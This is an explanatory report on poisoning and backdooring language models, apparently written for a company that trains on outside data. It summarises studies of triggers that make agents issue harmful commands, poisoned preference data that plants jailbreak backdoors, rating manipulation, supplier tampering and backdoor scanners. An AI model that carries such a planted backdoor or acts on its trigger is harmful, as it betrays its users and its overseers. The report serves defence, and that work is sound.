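Gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, since almost any random output will do. Souly and colleagues left open whether the same number of poisoned documents would be enough for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour, and they didn't test whether the gibberish survived post-training. They did test whether the language switch survived, by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack success rate in Pythia close to zero. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason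 to write them.

### A harmful action that survived post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through post-training. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that would let an outsider run software on the user's machine. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text in the main runs. They then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent, which carries out a user's requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. This training had three stages: worked examples, preferences between pairs of answers, and practice on tasks with checkable results.

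One kind of trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent. For each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger, Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses and checked whether any contained the harmful command. They also reported the rate for single responses. The results after all three stages, averaged over three training runs, were:

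| Model | Ordinary-text trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary-text trigger, one try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are for the more effective of two poison designs. With the other design, the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the command on 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary-text trigger and on none with the rare trigger. As before, a prompt counted if the agent gave the command in any of 32 tries.

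Hu and colleagues counted whether any of 32 tries succeeded because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. If every try with the rare trigger had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.018)³²) would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The successes were concentrated on those prompts, where the command appeared in five or six of the 32 responses on average.

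Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Across five benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned agents also matched the clean ones at writing correct commands. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from the test prompts, at most 0.06% of responses contained the harmful command.

Post-training made the backdoor easier to see. After pretraining, the largest model gave the command at least once in 32 tries on 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary-text trigger. The first stage of post-training raised this to 92.0%, and the other two stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues say the rate was lower before post-training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could badly underestimate the danger.

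Hu and colleagues' abstract reports the 92% result and a positive result at 0.0005% poison in the same sentence, but the two results come from different triggers. The runs at 0.01% and 0.0005% used the rare trigger, with one training run at each dose. With that trigger, the largest agent gave the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The single-try rates were 4.0%, 0.04% and 0.07%. Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly higher rate at the smallest dose, compared with one 20 times larger, to chance. They saw no harmful commands on the same tasks without the trigger, so the 1.4%, or about 14 prompts, is probably a real but very weak effect.

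With the ordinary-text trigger, 250 documents produced no successes at any model size, and 2,500 documents produced none after post-training in the two smaller models. Hu and colleagues didn't test 2,500 documents with this trigger on the largest model, so it is unknown how many poisoned documents the 92.7% result requires.

### Comparing the doses

The two studies used documents of different lengths, which may be why they seem to disagree about 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, so each averaged about 200 tokens. Their 250 documents therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250.

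Their 2,500-document runs make a fairer comparison. With about half a million tokens of poison, the gibberish attack worked at every model size, while models produced the harmful command on at most 1.4% of prompts. The 92.7% result came from about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues needed. The gap may arise partly because the command is harder to teach and partly because it had to survive post-training. The experiments can't separate these causes, because one team measured gibberish before post-training and the other measured commands mainly after it.

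The earlier estimate of 190,000 pages for 250 poisoned comments also depends on comment length. Those comments averaged only about 50 tokens each, so matching 420,000 tokens would take more than 8,000 comments and, at the same success rate, attempts on more than 6 million pages. It isn't known whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more, so the number of pages needed could be anywhere between these two estimates.

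### Count or share

Hu and colleagues' main results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because all their models saw the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% poison. In a few extra runs, they put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into training sets of different lengths. After post-training, the rates of at least one success in 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Neither number nor share explains that pattern. The medium model had averaged only 4.0% with about ten times as many poisoned documents, so chance differences between runs are probably large.

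Fine-tuning experiments are easier to repeat and give clearer evidence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. But the number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Lowering the learning rate raised the number from 20 to 90.

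In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. They trained an agent to add a hidden harmful action to its normal work, and counted the backdoor as learned if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. Training with 750 failed even when they made up 49% of the data. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with almost the same final training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the study tested dilution over a narrower range than the hundredfold one used by Souly and colleagues.

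The ratio of clean to poisoned examples had a different effect, changing how often models took the harmful action without the trigger. Among models that learned the backdoor, 31 of 36 took the action on at most 2% of ordinary requests when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The rest took it on ordinary requests more often, which makes the backdoor much easier to notice.

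Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists, which contained no German words. Every prompt included the same trigger. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, written without the instruction and paired with prompts that lacked the trigger. With this data added, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the trigger appeared, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

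They explain that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so those examples don't show which one goes with German. In a simple regression model of the problem, the fit links German mainly to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link, which leaves the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and vanished when the data were all clean or all poisoned. There also had to be enough poisoned examples. In an experiment with a different trait and model, 600 poisoned examples among many clean ones produced the trait in 77.3% of triggered responses, and 100 produced it in 7.7%.

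So the number of poisoned examples is a better guide than their share of the training data to whether a model will learn a planted behaviour. The thresholds above range from 20 to about 1,000 examples, depending on the behaviour and the training settings. The share affects whether the behaviour stays hidden. In pretraining, clean text always greatly outnumbers poison, so the company shouldn't expect to make a backdoor harmless by adding more web text.

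### Why one effect grew with model size and another faded

Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after post-training, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference for one brand. The experiments differ in several ways.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Model sizes | Training tokens | Largest dose of poison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
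| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, prompt leaks and lost refusals after a trigger; biased comparisons without one | 0.6 to 7 billion | 100 billion at every size | 100 million tokens | Varies by attack |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.6 to 13 billion | 20 per parameter in standard runs | About 840,000 tokens | Average rise in perplexity |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference without a trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 40 per parameter | 2.6 to 52 million tokens, rising with size | Which of two sentences the model finds likelier |
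| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion at every size | About 100 million tokens | Command in any of 32 tries, or in one |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes a weak backdoor look stronger, but it doesn't explain the growth with model size. With the ordinary-text trigger, the single-try success rate also rose, from 0.7% in the smallest model to 50.9% in the largest.

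Token counts make the comparison harder. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, and therefore more poison, yet these models lost a larger share of the effect. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of having less training text per parameter.

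The type of behaviour probably explains more of why some poisoning survives instruction tuning better. Instruction tuning covers ordinary questions, such as which of two products is better, so it can weaken a brand preference even if nobody is looking for one. Clean tuning examples rarely or never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to change how the model responds to it.

Zhang and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their attack on refusals did not survive even though it had a trigger, perhaps because safety training includes so many refusals. Their biased comparisons survived without a trigger, in models larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained.

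The increase with model size is also better established for Hu and colleagues' ordinary-text trigger than for their rare one. With the ordinary-text trigger, the rates for at least one of 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% in the three medium-sized models, and the lowest rate among the large models was 87.9%. With the rare trigger, the ranges overlap, at 0.3% to 9.4% for the medium models and 3.8% to 20.0% for the large ones.

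Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating a long way from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and commercial developers do far more post-training. But clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor from Hu and colleagues' models, and when Souly and colleagues did remove one, they used tuning that directly opposed the planted behaviour. This supports the earlier warning against relying on further training to remove backdoors.

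## Accepting fine-tuning data, user feedback and models from others

After pretraining, the company still takes in three things from outsiders: fine-tuning examples, judgements of its model's answers, and the supplier's finished model. This material is much scarcer than web text, so each item counts for more. One false label among 5,000 marked submissions is 0.02% of the fine-tuning data. A 200-token comment among 100 billion tokens of pretraining text is 0.0000002%, a share 100,000 times smaller.

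This material also affects a model's answers more directly than web pages do. A fine-tuning example pairs an input with the exact answer the model should give. Feedback that one answer is good can make similar answers more likely everywhere. In a finished model, someone else has already set every parameter. All of this comes late in training, so little clean data follows to weaken its effect.

### Fine-tuning examples

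In the fine-tuning experiments described above, between 20 and about 1,000 poisoned examples were enough to plant a behaviour. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) tests this kind of attack in counselling, a sensitive use. It fine-tuned two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on counselling conversations, a few of which taught the model to recommend a particular antidepressant after a trigger. The models learned this reliably when less than 0.6% of the data was poisoned, as measured by the first response after the trigger in each conversation. They seldom recommended the drug without the trigger, and professional evaluators found the counselling otherwise largely unchanged.

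In a set of 5,000 submissions, 0.6% would be 30, which one labeller could mark in an afternoon. An outsider might not need to be hired as a labeller, since developers may adopt a public dataset because it raises a benchmark score.

### How preferences become a training signal

Developers can use the pairs of answers that labellers have compared to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B:

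P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

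Suppose all the pairs are alike and attackers reverse a share q of the choices. The gap between the better answer's score and the worse one's then settles at ln((1 − q)/q). If q is 10%, the better answer scores 2.2 higher. The gap reaches zero only when q is 50%, so attackers who reverse choices at random must reverse about half of them to change which answer scores higher.

If an attacker uses a trigger that appears only in their own prompts, q is 100% among those prompts, however few there are. A reward model that learns to recognise the trigger can score the answers to those prompts backwards and score all other answers correctly.

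### False preferences from labellers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested feedback poisoning on about 42,500 preference pairs concerning harmful requests. In 212 of them, or 0.5%, they added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the preference. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on clean data scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After poisoning, it did so in about 74% of pairs without the trigger but only 42.5% of pairs with it.

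Passing the reversal on to the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters responded harmfully to the trigger only when 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100, were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr tested 224 prompts with one response each. A dishonest labeller can write a prompt and choose between answers, but the model writes the answers, and training can reward a harmful answer only if the model happens to produce one. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts for both stages.

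Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO in *PoisonBench* to compare 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they poisoned 3% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic after a trigger. They measured how much more often a poisoned model mentioned it than a clean model did.

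Averaged over four targets, the increase in how often a model mentioned the target ranged from 0.7 percentage points in one model to 82 in another. Results for a single model varied almost as much, with Llama-3-8b mentioning one target 6 points more often and another 86. When Fu and colleagues changed only the trigger, the figure for the weaker target ranged from 5 to 97. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. A supplier's report that one attack failed is therefore very weak evidence that another would fail.

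Another test poisoned 5% of a different dataset to make answers worse in a chosen respect. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automatic scorer's scale, but honesty fell by at most 12.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%. They concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their own fitted curves suggest otherwise. For Llama-3-8b and the weaker target, the formula is ln f = 143r − 7.4, where f is the fraction of answers that mention the target and r is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies f by about four, but 0.1% poison raises it by only about 15%, from 0.06% of answers to 0.07%.

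Other results also suggest that preference data is a less reliable way to attack a model than fine-tuning examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10% of the preference pairs trained two models to disparage AI whenever the subject came up. This raised both models' attack success rate on new prompts, but the training carried over only partially. The models gave the poisoned answers a higher probability than the clean ones, but often still didn't write such answers themselves.

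However, testing one stage at a time can hide a risk. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with fine-tuning data that included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training on harmful requests, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the compliance rate to nearly zero.

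But the backdoor remained. When the preference data was also slightly poisoned, the attack succeeded again, in some cases on every triggered prompt. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked on all but the smallest model. Sanderson and colleagues describe each attacker as seemingly negligible in isolation. That is an overstatement for DPO, where poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs achieved a 92.8% success rate without any poisoning in the earlier stage.

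Rando and Tramèr put the poisoned answers into the fine-tuning data as well as the preferences, for simplicity, and wrote that the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues found that, with PPO, poisoning 5% of the preferences alone had almost no effect. The two studies used different models and measures, so the disagreement is unresolved, but the attack may need more than 5% poison when the fine-tuning data is clean.

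### Ratings from users

Tay, the Twitter chatbot mentioned earlier, was an early example of the risk of learning from users. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016 with the personality of a 19-year-old American and intended it to learn from the people who talked to it. Some of them fed it racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

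Tay is weaker evidence about poisoning than its fame suggests. Many of its worst tweets came from users who told it to repeat their words, which a program can do without learning anything. Others were replies to ordinary questions, including one in which it said the Holocaust was made up. Microsoft never explained how much of this behavior Tay had learned, so we can't use the case to estimate how many hostile messages it takes to change a model.

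Developers today usually collect ratings and retrain in batches, as the company does each month. *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing* explains that user ratings are appealing because they cost nothing to collect and users could supply far more of them than paid labellers. A user has less control than a labeller, though, and can only write prompts and click approval or disapproval.

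Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether that is enough. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts that led the model to give a false answer some of the time, then approved the false answers and disapproved of the true ones. They mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined set.

| What the ratings promoted | Result when the model chose between two answers | Result when it answered freely |
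|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | False answer rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 81% | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | Insecure version chosen 53% of the time | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The column of free answers matters more, because people rarely give a chatbot two options. With two options, a result of 51% means that the model was guessing, not that it had learned to treat the animal as real. Free answers about the invented animal and the news stayed true even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, 16% of free answers were false. Hillel and colleagues say in their abstract that a single user can cause persistent changes to a model, but to change its factual answers, that user would need to supply thousands of ratings and go unnoticed.

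The code result is more worrying because the model already knew how to write insecure code, and the ratings only had to make it do so regularly. Diluting the poisoned ratings didn't help much either. With 100 of them among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, though only in the two-option test. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, the effects were much smaller, at 11% in the two-option test and 5% in free answers. They tested open models, and a commercial developer may filter ratings in ways they couldn't study.

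A rival could also pay for ratings. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* considers a company that hires people to "like" a competitor's worst output, so that the competitor's next model learns the wrong preferences. To the publisher, this would look like a month in which readers rated spam unusually highly.

The obvious defence is to look for suspicious raters. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording how well the system has verified each rater's identity, and raising an alert when ratings look automated or when one group of users starts to skew the results. The company could also cap how many ratings any account contributes to a month's training. An attacker can get round a cap by using many accounts, but that takes more work.

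Discarding every unusual rater is risky, because honest people are inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. So a filter meant to catch saboteurs could itself change the model's values. Harmful feedback can also come from users who aren't saboteurs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a logged conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

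### Training shared among many participants

Suppose 100 publishers want a common spam screener but won't show each other their submissions. In federated learning, each one trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the change in the parameters, Δ. A central server averages the changes:

new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀) / 100

If the server averages changes from 100 publishers, one that trains on false labels moves the result by only a hundredth of its own change. But the server never sees the data, so a dishonest publisher can also send a change that no honest training would produce. If the server accepts changes of any size, a large enough one can outweigh the other 99. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that an attacker chosen for just one round could use this method to make the shared model perform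 a hidden task perfectly. A simple defence is to cap the size of each change. With a cap of C, no publisher can move the average by more than C/100 in a round.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that laboratory studies had exaggerated the danger by assuming unrealistic attackers. They studied attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, under conditions like those of commercial systems, and found that simple defences that use few resources kept the harm small. The number of devices an attacker controls matters. For example, if an attacker controlled 1,000 of the million phones running a keyboard app, and a server picked 100 phones at random for each round of training, about 90% of rounds would include no hostile phone, and most of the others would include just one.

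The argument is convincing for attacks on accuracy, but a backdoor needs much less influence. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes an attack that accounts for what other participants will probably send in later rounds. The resulting backdoors lasted through many honest updates, although the attacker took part in only a small fraction of rounds. This doesn't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues, who studied attacks with a different goal. Their reassuring conclusion also depends on having a very large number of participants, whereas one dishonest member in a group of ten publishers is 10% of every round.

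Newer training methods have a similar weakness. Some developers replace human preferences with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, so there are no preference labels for an outsider to falsify. But Sanderson and colleagues note that other researchers have poisoned such training in a decentralised setting, where untrusted computers generate the answers the model learns from.

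### Models and training from a supplier

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with attacks by model suppliers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model or downloads one and adapts it. They built a classifier for American street signs that worked normally, except that it read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a particular sticker. After they retrained the network for another task, the backdoor still reduced accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

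Duddu and colleagues point out that a model supplier may build a backdoor into the network's architecture, whereas data suppliers can't alter the model's settings. A hired training service can also tamper selectively with the customer's data. Promptfoo's *RLHF preference data poisoning* describes a platform that changes only the preferences on a subject the attacker cares about.

The service might be able to attack a model without changing the data, by choosing the order in which the model trains on it. Models usually train on small batches, each of which gives a rough estimate of the direction in which the parameters should move. When the order is random, the errors in these estimates tend to cancel out. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) chose the order so that the errors accumulated in a direction that suited the attacker. A single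 pass in such an order could slow learning or undo earlier progress, and some orders planted a backdoor. The examples themselves were unchanged, so checking the dataset's hash would not have detected the attack. The experiments used fairly small image and text models, and nobody has shown the attack on a large language model's full training run.

In October 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said its commercial models were unaffected.

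Most documented incidents with downloaded models involve malicious code rather than malicious behaviour in the weights (the trained parameters). Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Loading such a file can run the instructions before the model is used. In February 2024, the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One of them gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it, though JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded it. A year later, another firm, ReversingLabs, found two more that the repository's scanner had missed.

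Security firms often call this kind of access a backdoor too, but it has nothing to do with learning. A scanner can look for the code, and a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, cannot contain it.

Neither precaution helps if the harmful behaviour is in the model's weights. In July 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with *PoisonGPT*. It edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, left its other answers almost unchanged, and uploaded it under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The file contained no malicious code. Well-documented cases of criminals hiding behaviour in weights are much harder to find than cases of malicious files. That may be because such attacks are rare, or because scanners can't recognise them.

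### What to ask a supplier

The company can't inspect everything it buys, but it can ask for records and test some of them. The answers below are useful even from an honest supplier, because it may have bought data or a base model from someone less careful.

| Question | What a good answer can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did you start from, and where did you get it? | Whose earlier work the company is also trusting | That the earlier developer's data and training were clean |
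| Who wrote and labelled the fine-tuning data, and can you trace each item to a person? | That the supplier can find and remove one contributor's work | That the contributors were honest, or that retraining is unnecessary after a removal |
| Do you train on users' ratings, and how much can one account contribute? | A limit on the influence of a single account | That different accounts belong to different people |
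| Did you test for attacks after the last stage of training? | That the results apply to the model on sale | That the tests included the attacker's trigger |
| Who ran the training, and who chose the order of the data? | Which people and firms had the chance to interfere | That none of them did |
| Can you rerun part of the training from your records? | That the stated data and order lead to a similar model | That the data was clean, or that small differences between the runs are innocent |
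| Will you send the weights in a format that cannot contain code? | That loading the weights will not run hidden instructions | That the weights are harmless, or that the software around them is |
| Will you sign the file and publish its hash? | That the company received the file the supplier signed | That nobody had tampered with it before the signature |
| Have you scanned the model for backdoors? | That one method found nothing | That the model has no backdoor |

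## Looking for poisoning and undoing it

Good records from a supplier lower the risk of poisoning but don't rule it out. Strangers write much of the company's own data, too. The company can screen that data before training, limit how much any one item can change the result, inspect the finished model, and repair or replace a model it no longer trusts.

### Screening the data

Outlier removal relies on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones. Much of the research on it concerns regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as how many people will read an article. One well-known defence, TRIM, fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats. The user has to choose how many examples TRIM discards, which means guessing how many an attacker has poisoned.

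Influence tracing works backward from a model's mistakes to the training examples that caused them. DUTI does this with a small trusted set of examples that the user knows to be clean. For example, the company's editors could check 200 submissions themselves, then find the old labels that most increase the model's errors on those 200. This is unlikely to expose a backdoor unless the trigger appears in the trusted set, because without the trigger, the poisoned examples hardly affect the model's errors on that set.

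Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested such defences on four real datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices. Their simulated attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and made each poisoned example less damaging so that it would look ordinary. When stealth was the attacker's main aim, most of the defences left the model less accurate than having no defence.

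They think this happens because a large number of poisoned points pull the model towards fitting them. The model's errors can then be larger on the clean points than on the poisoned ones, so TRIM discards the clean points. In one artificial example, it discarded several clean points and kept every poisoned one.

DUTI often did better, because the attacker couldn't alter its trusted examples, but it did badly on the house prices. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also built a defence, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is and discards examples outside the expected range, so the user doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. BayesClean beat most of the other defences once more than roughly 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned.

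Few attackers could supply that much of a language model's data, so these results don't show whether screening would catch 30 bad labels among 5,000, but they do show that it can make a model worse. The company should train one model with screening and one without, and compare them on submissions its editors have checked.

### Limiting the influence of one item

In 1988, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on how much malicious data any learning algorithm can tolerate. To guarantee an error rate of at most e, the malicious share of the data must be below e/(1 + e). For an error rate of 5%, that is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

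An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 honest submissions are press releases, and only the labels show whether the editors treat press releases as spam. An attacker adds 50 more press releases with the opposite label. The algorithm now has 50 press releases with each label and can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges every press release, which is 5% of honest submissions. The attacker supplied 50 of 1,050 examples, or 4.8%. Keeping the poison below the limit doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will learn correctly, and a practical algorithm may fail with much less poison.

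The limit also does not cover backdoors, because it applies to error averaged over ordinary inputs. If a trigger appears in one submission in a million, misjudging every triggered submission adds only 0.0001 percentage points to a model's overall error.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured both effects in simple image classifiers. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, one classifier correctly identified 84.55% of ordinary clothing pictures, the same share as without poisoning. It also gave the attacker's answer for 99.2% of pictures containing the trigger, with one attempt per picture. Across all 18 backdoored classifiers, the attack success rate was at least 96.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Random wrong labels were easier to notice in some classifiers. When 20% of the data was mislabelled,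 one classifier's accuracy fell by 7 points.

Voting among separately trained models can give a guarantee that covers backdoors. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a method in 2020 that splits the training data into many parts, using a hash of each item to assign it to a part. The defender trains a separate model on each part, and the answer with the most votes wins. Adding or removing one item changes only one part, so it can alter at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two.

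Suppose the company trains 251 models, and 191 classify a submission as genuine while 60 classify it as spam, a lead of 131 votes. Even if 65 poisoned items had each changed a vote, the lead without them would still be at least 131 − 2 × 65 = 1, so the decision would be the same. With 66 poisoned items, the decision might be different. The guarantee applies to each submission separately, including any that contains a trigger. Rewriting an existing item can count as two changes, because the new version may go to a different part.

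The company has only 5,000 marked submissions, so each of the 251 models would learn from about 20. That might be enough if every model started from the supplier's model, but a backdoor in the supplier's model could then control all 251 votes. The guarantee wouldn't cover that backdoor, because it applies only to the data that the company divided.

The method is far too costly for pretraining. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, an answer needs a lead of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest training run 501 ways would give each model about 520 million tokens, enough for a model of about 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Training 501 full-sized models would cost 501 times as much and need 501 times as much text. Either way, every answer would require running all 501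 models. Language models also write free text, so they would have to vote on each token instead of choosing from a short list of answers.

### Inspecting the trained model

A backdoor scanner examines a finished model, so a buyer can use one without seeing the training data. Many older scanners use trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that forces a particular answer. The search is manageable for a classifier with ten possible answers, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a seven-token response has about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities.

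Recent scanners narrow the search by using side effects of backdoor training. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fixed response that many backdoors produce. A model learns this response so thoroughly that, given the first token, it tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. The scanner appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues all of them in the same way.

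In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. When given only the markers that come before a user's message, the models often reproduced those examples, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 outputs, picks out recurring strings, and tests which of them sharply change the model's behaviour.

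A third scanner, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models.

| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 54 of 55 | 1 of 55 | Probabilities of the next token |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | The weights |
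| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 | No separate figure | The weights |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, first version | All | 2 of 6, after a change in training settings | The weights, and clean models for comparison |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected version | All | 0 of 6 | The same |

The first row covers models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that Shen and colleagues made themselves. Their scanner also correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters.

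The false alarm rates are uncertain because the researchers tested so few clean models. A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still have a false alarm rate of about 20%. The two false alarms in the table came from models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, a setting a buyer often wouldn't know.

Scanners also tend to do best on models that their own makers prepared. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the 2025 scanner by Shen and colleagues on their own models, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within a day. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own scanner, but Shen and colleagues had themselves found that an attacker who knew how theirs worked could get a model below its detection threshold, although this took poisoning 20% of the fine-tuning data and altering another 20%.

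If backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false alarm rate can flag more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models in a repository have backdoors, and a scanner detects 90% of them and flags 2% of the clean models. It will flag 9 backdoored models and about 20 clean ones. Scanners that recover a trigger or a response make it easier to identify false alarms, because someone can test whether the recovered trigger or response works.

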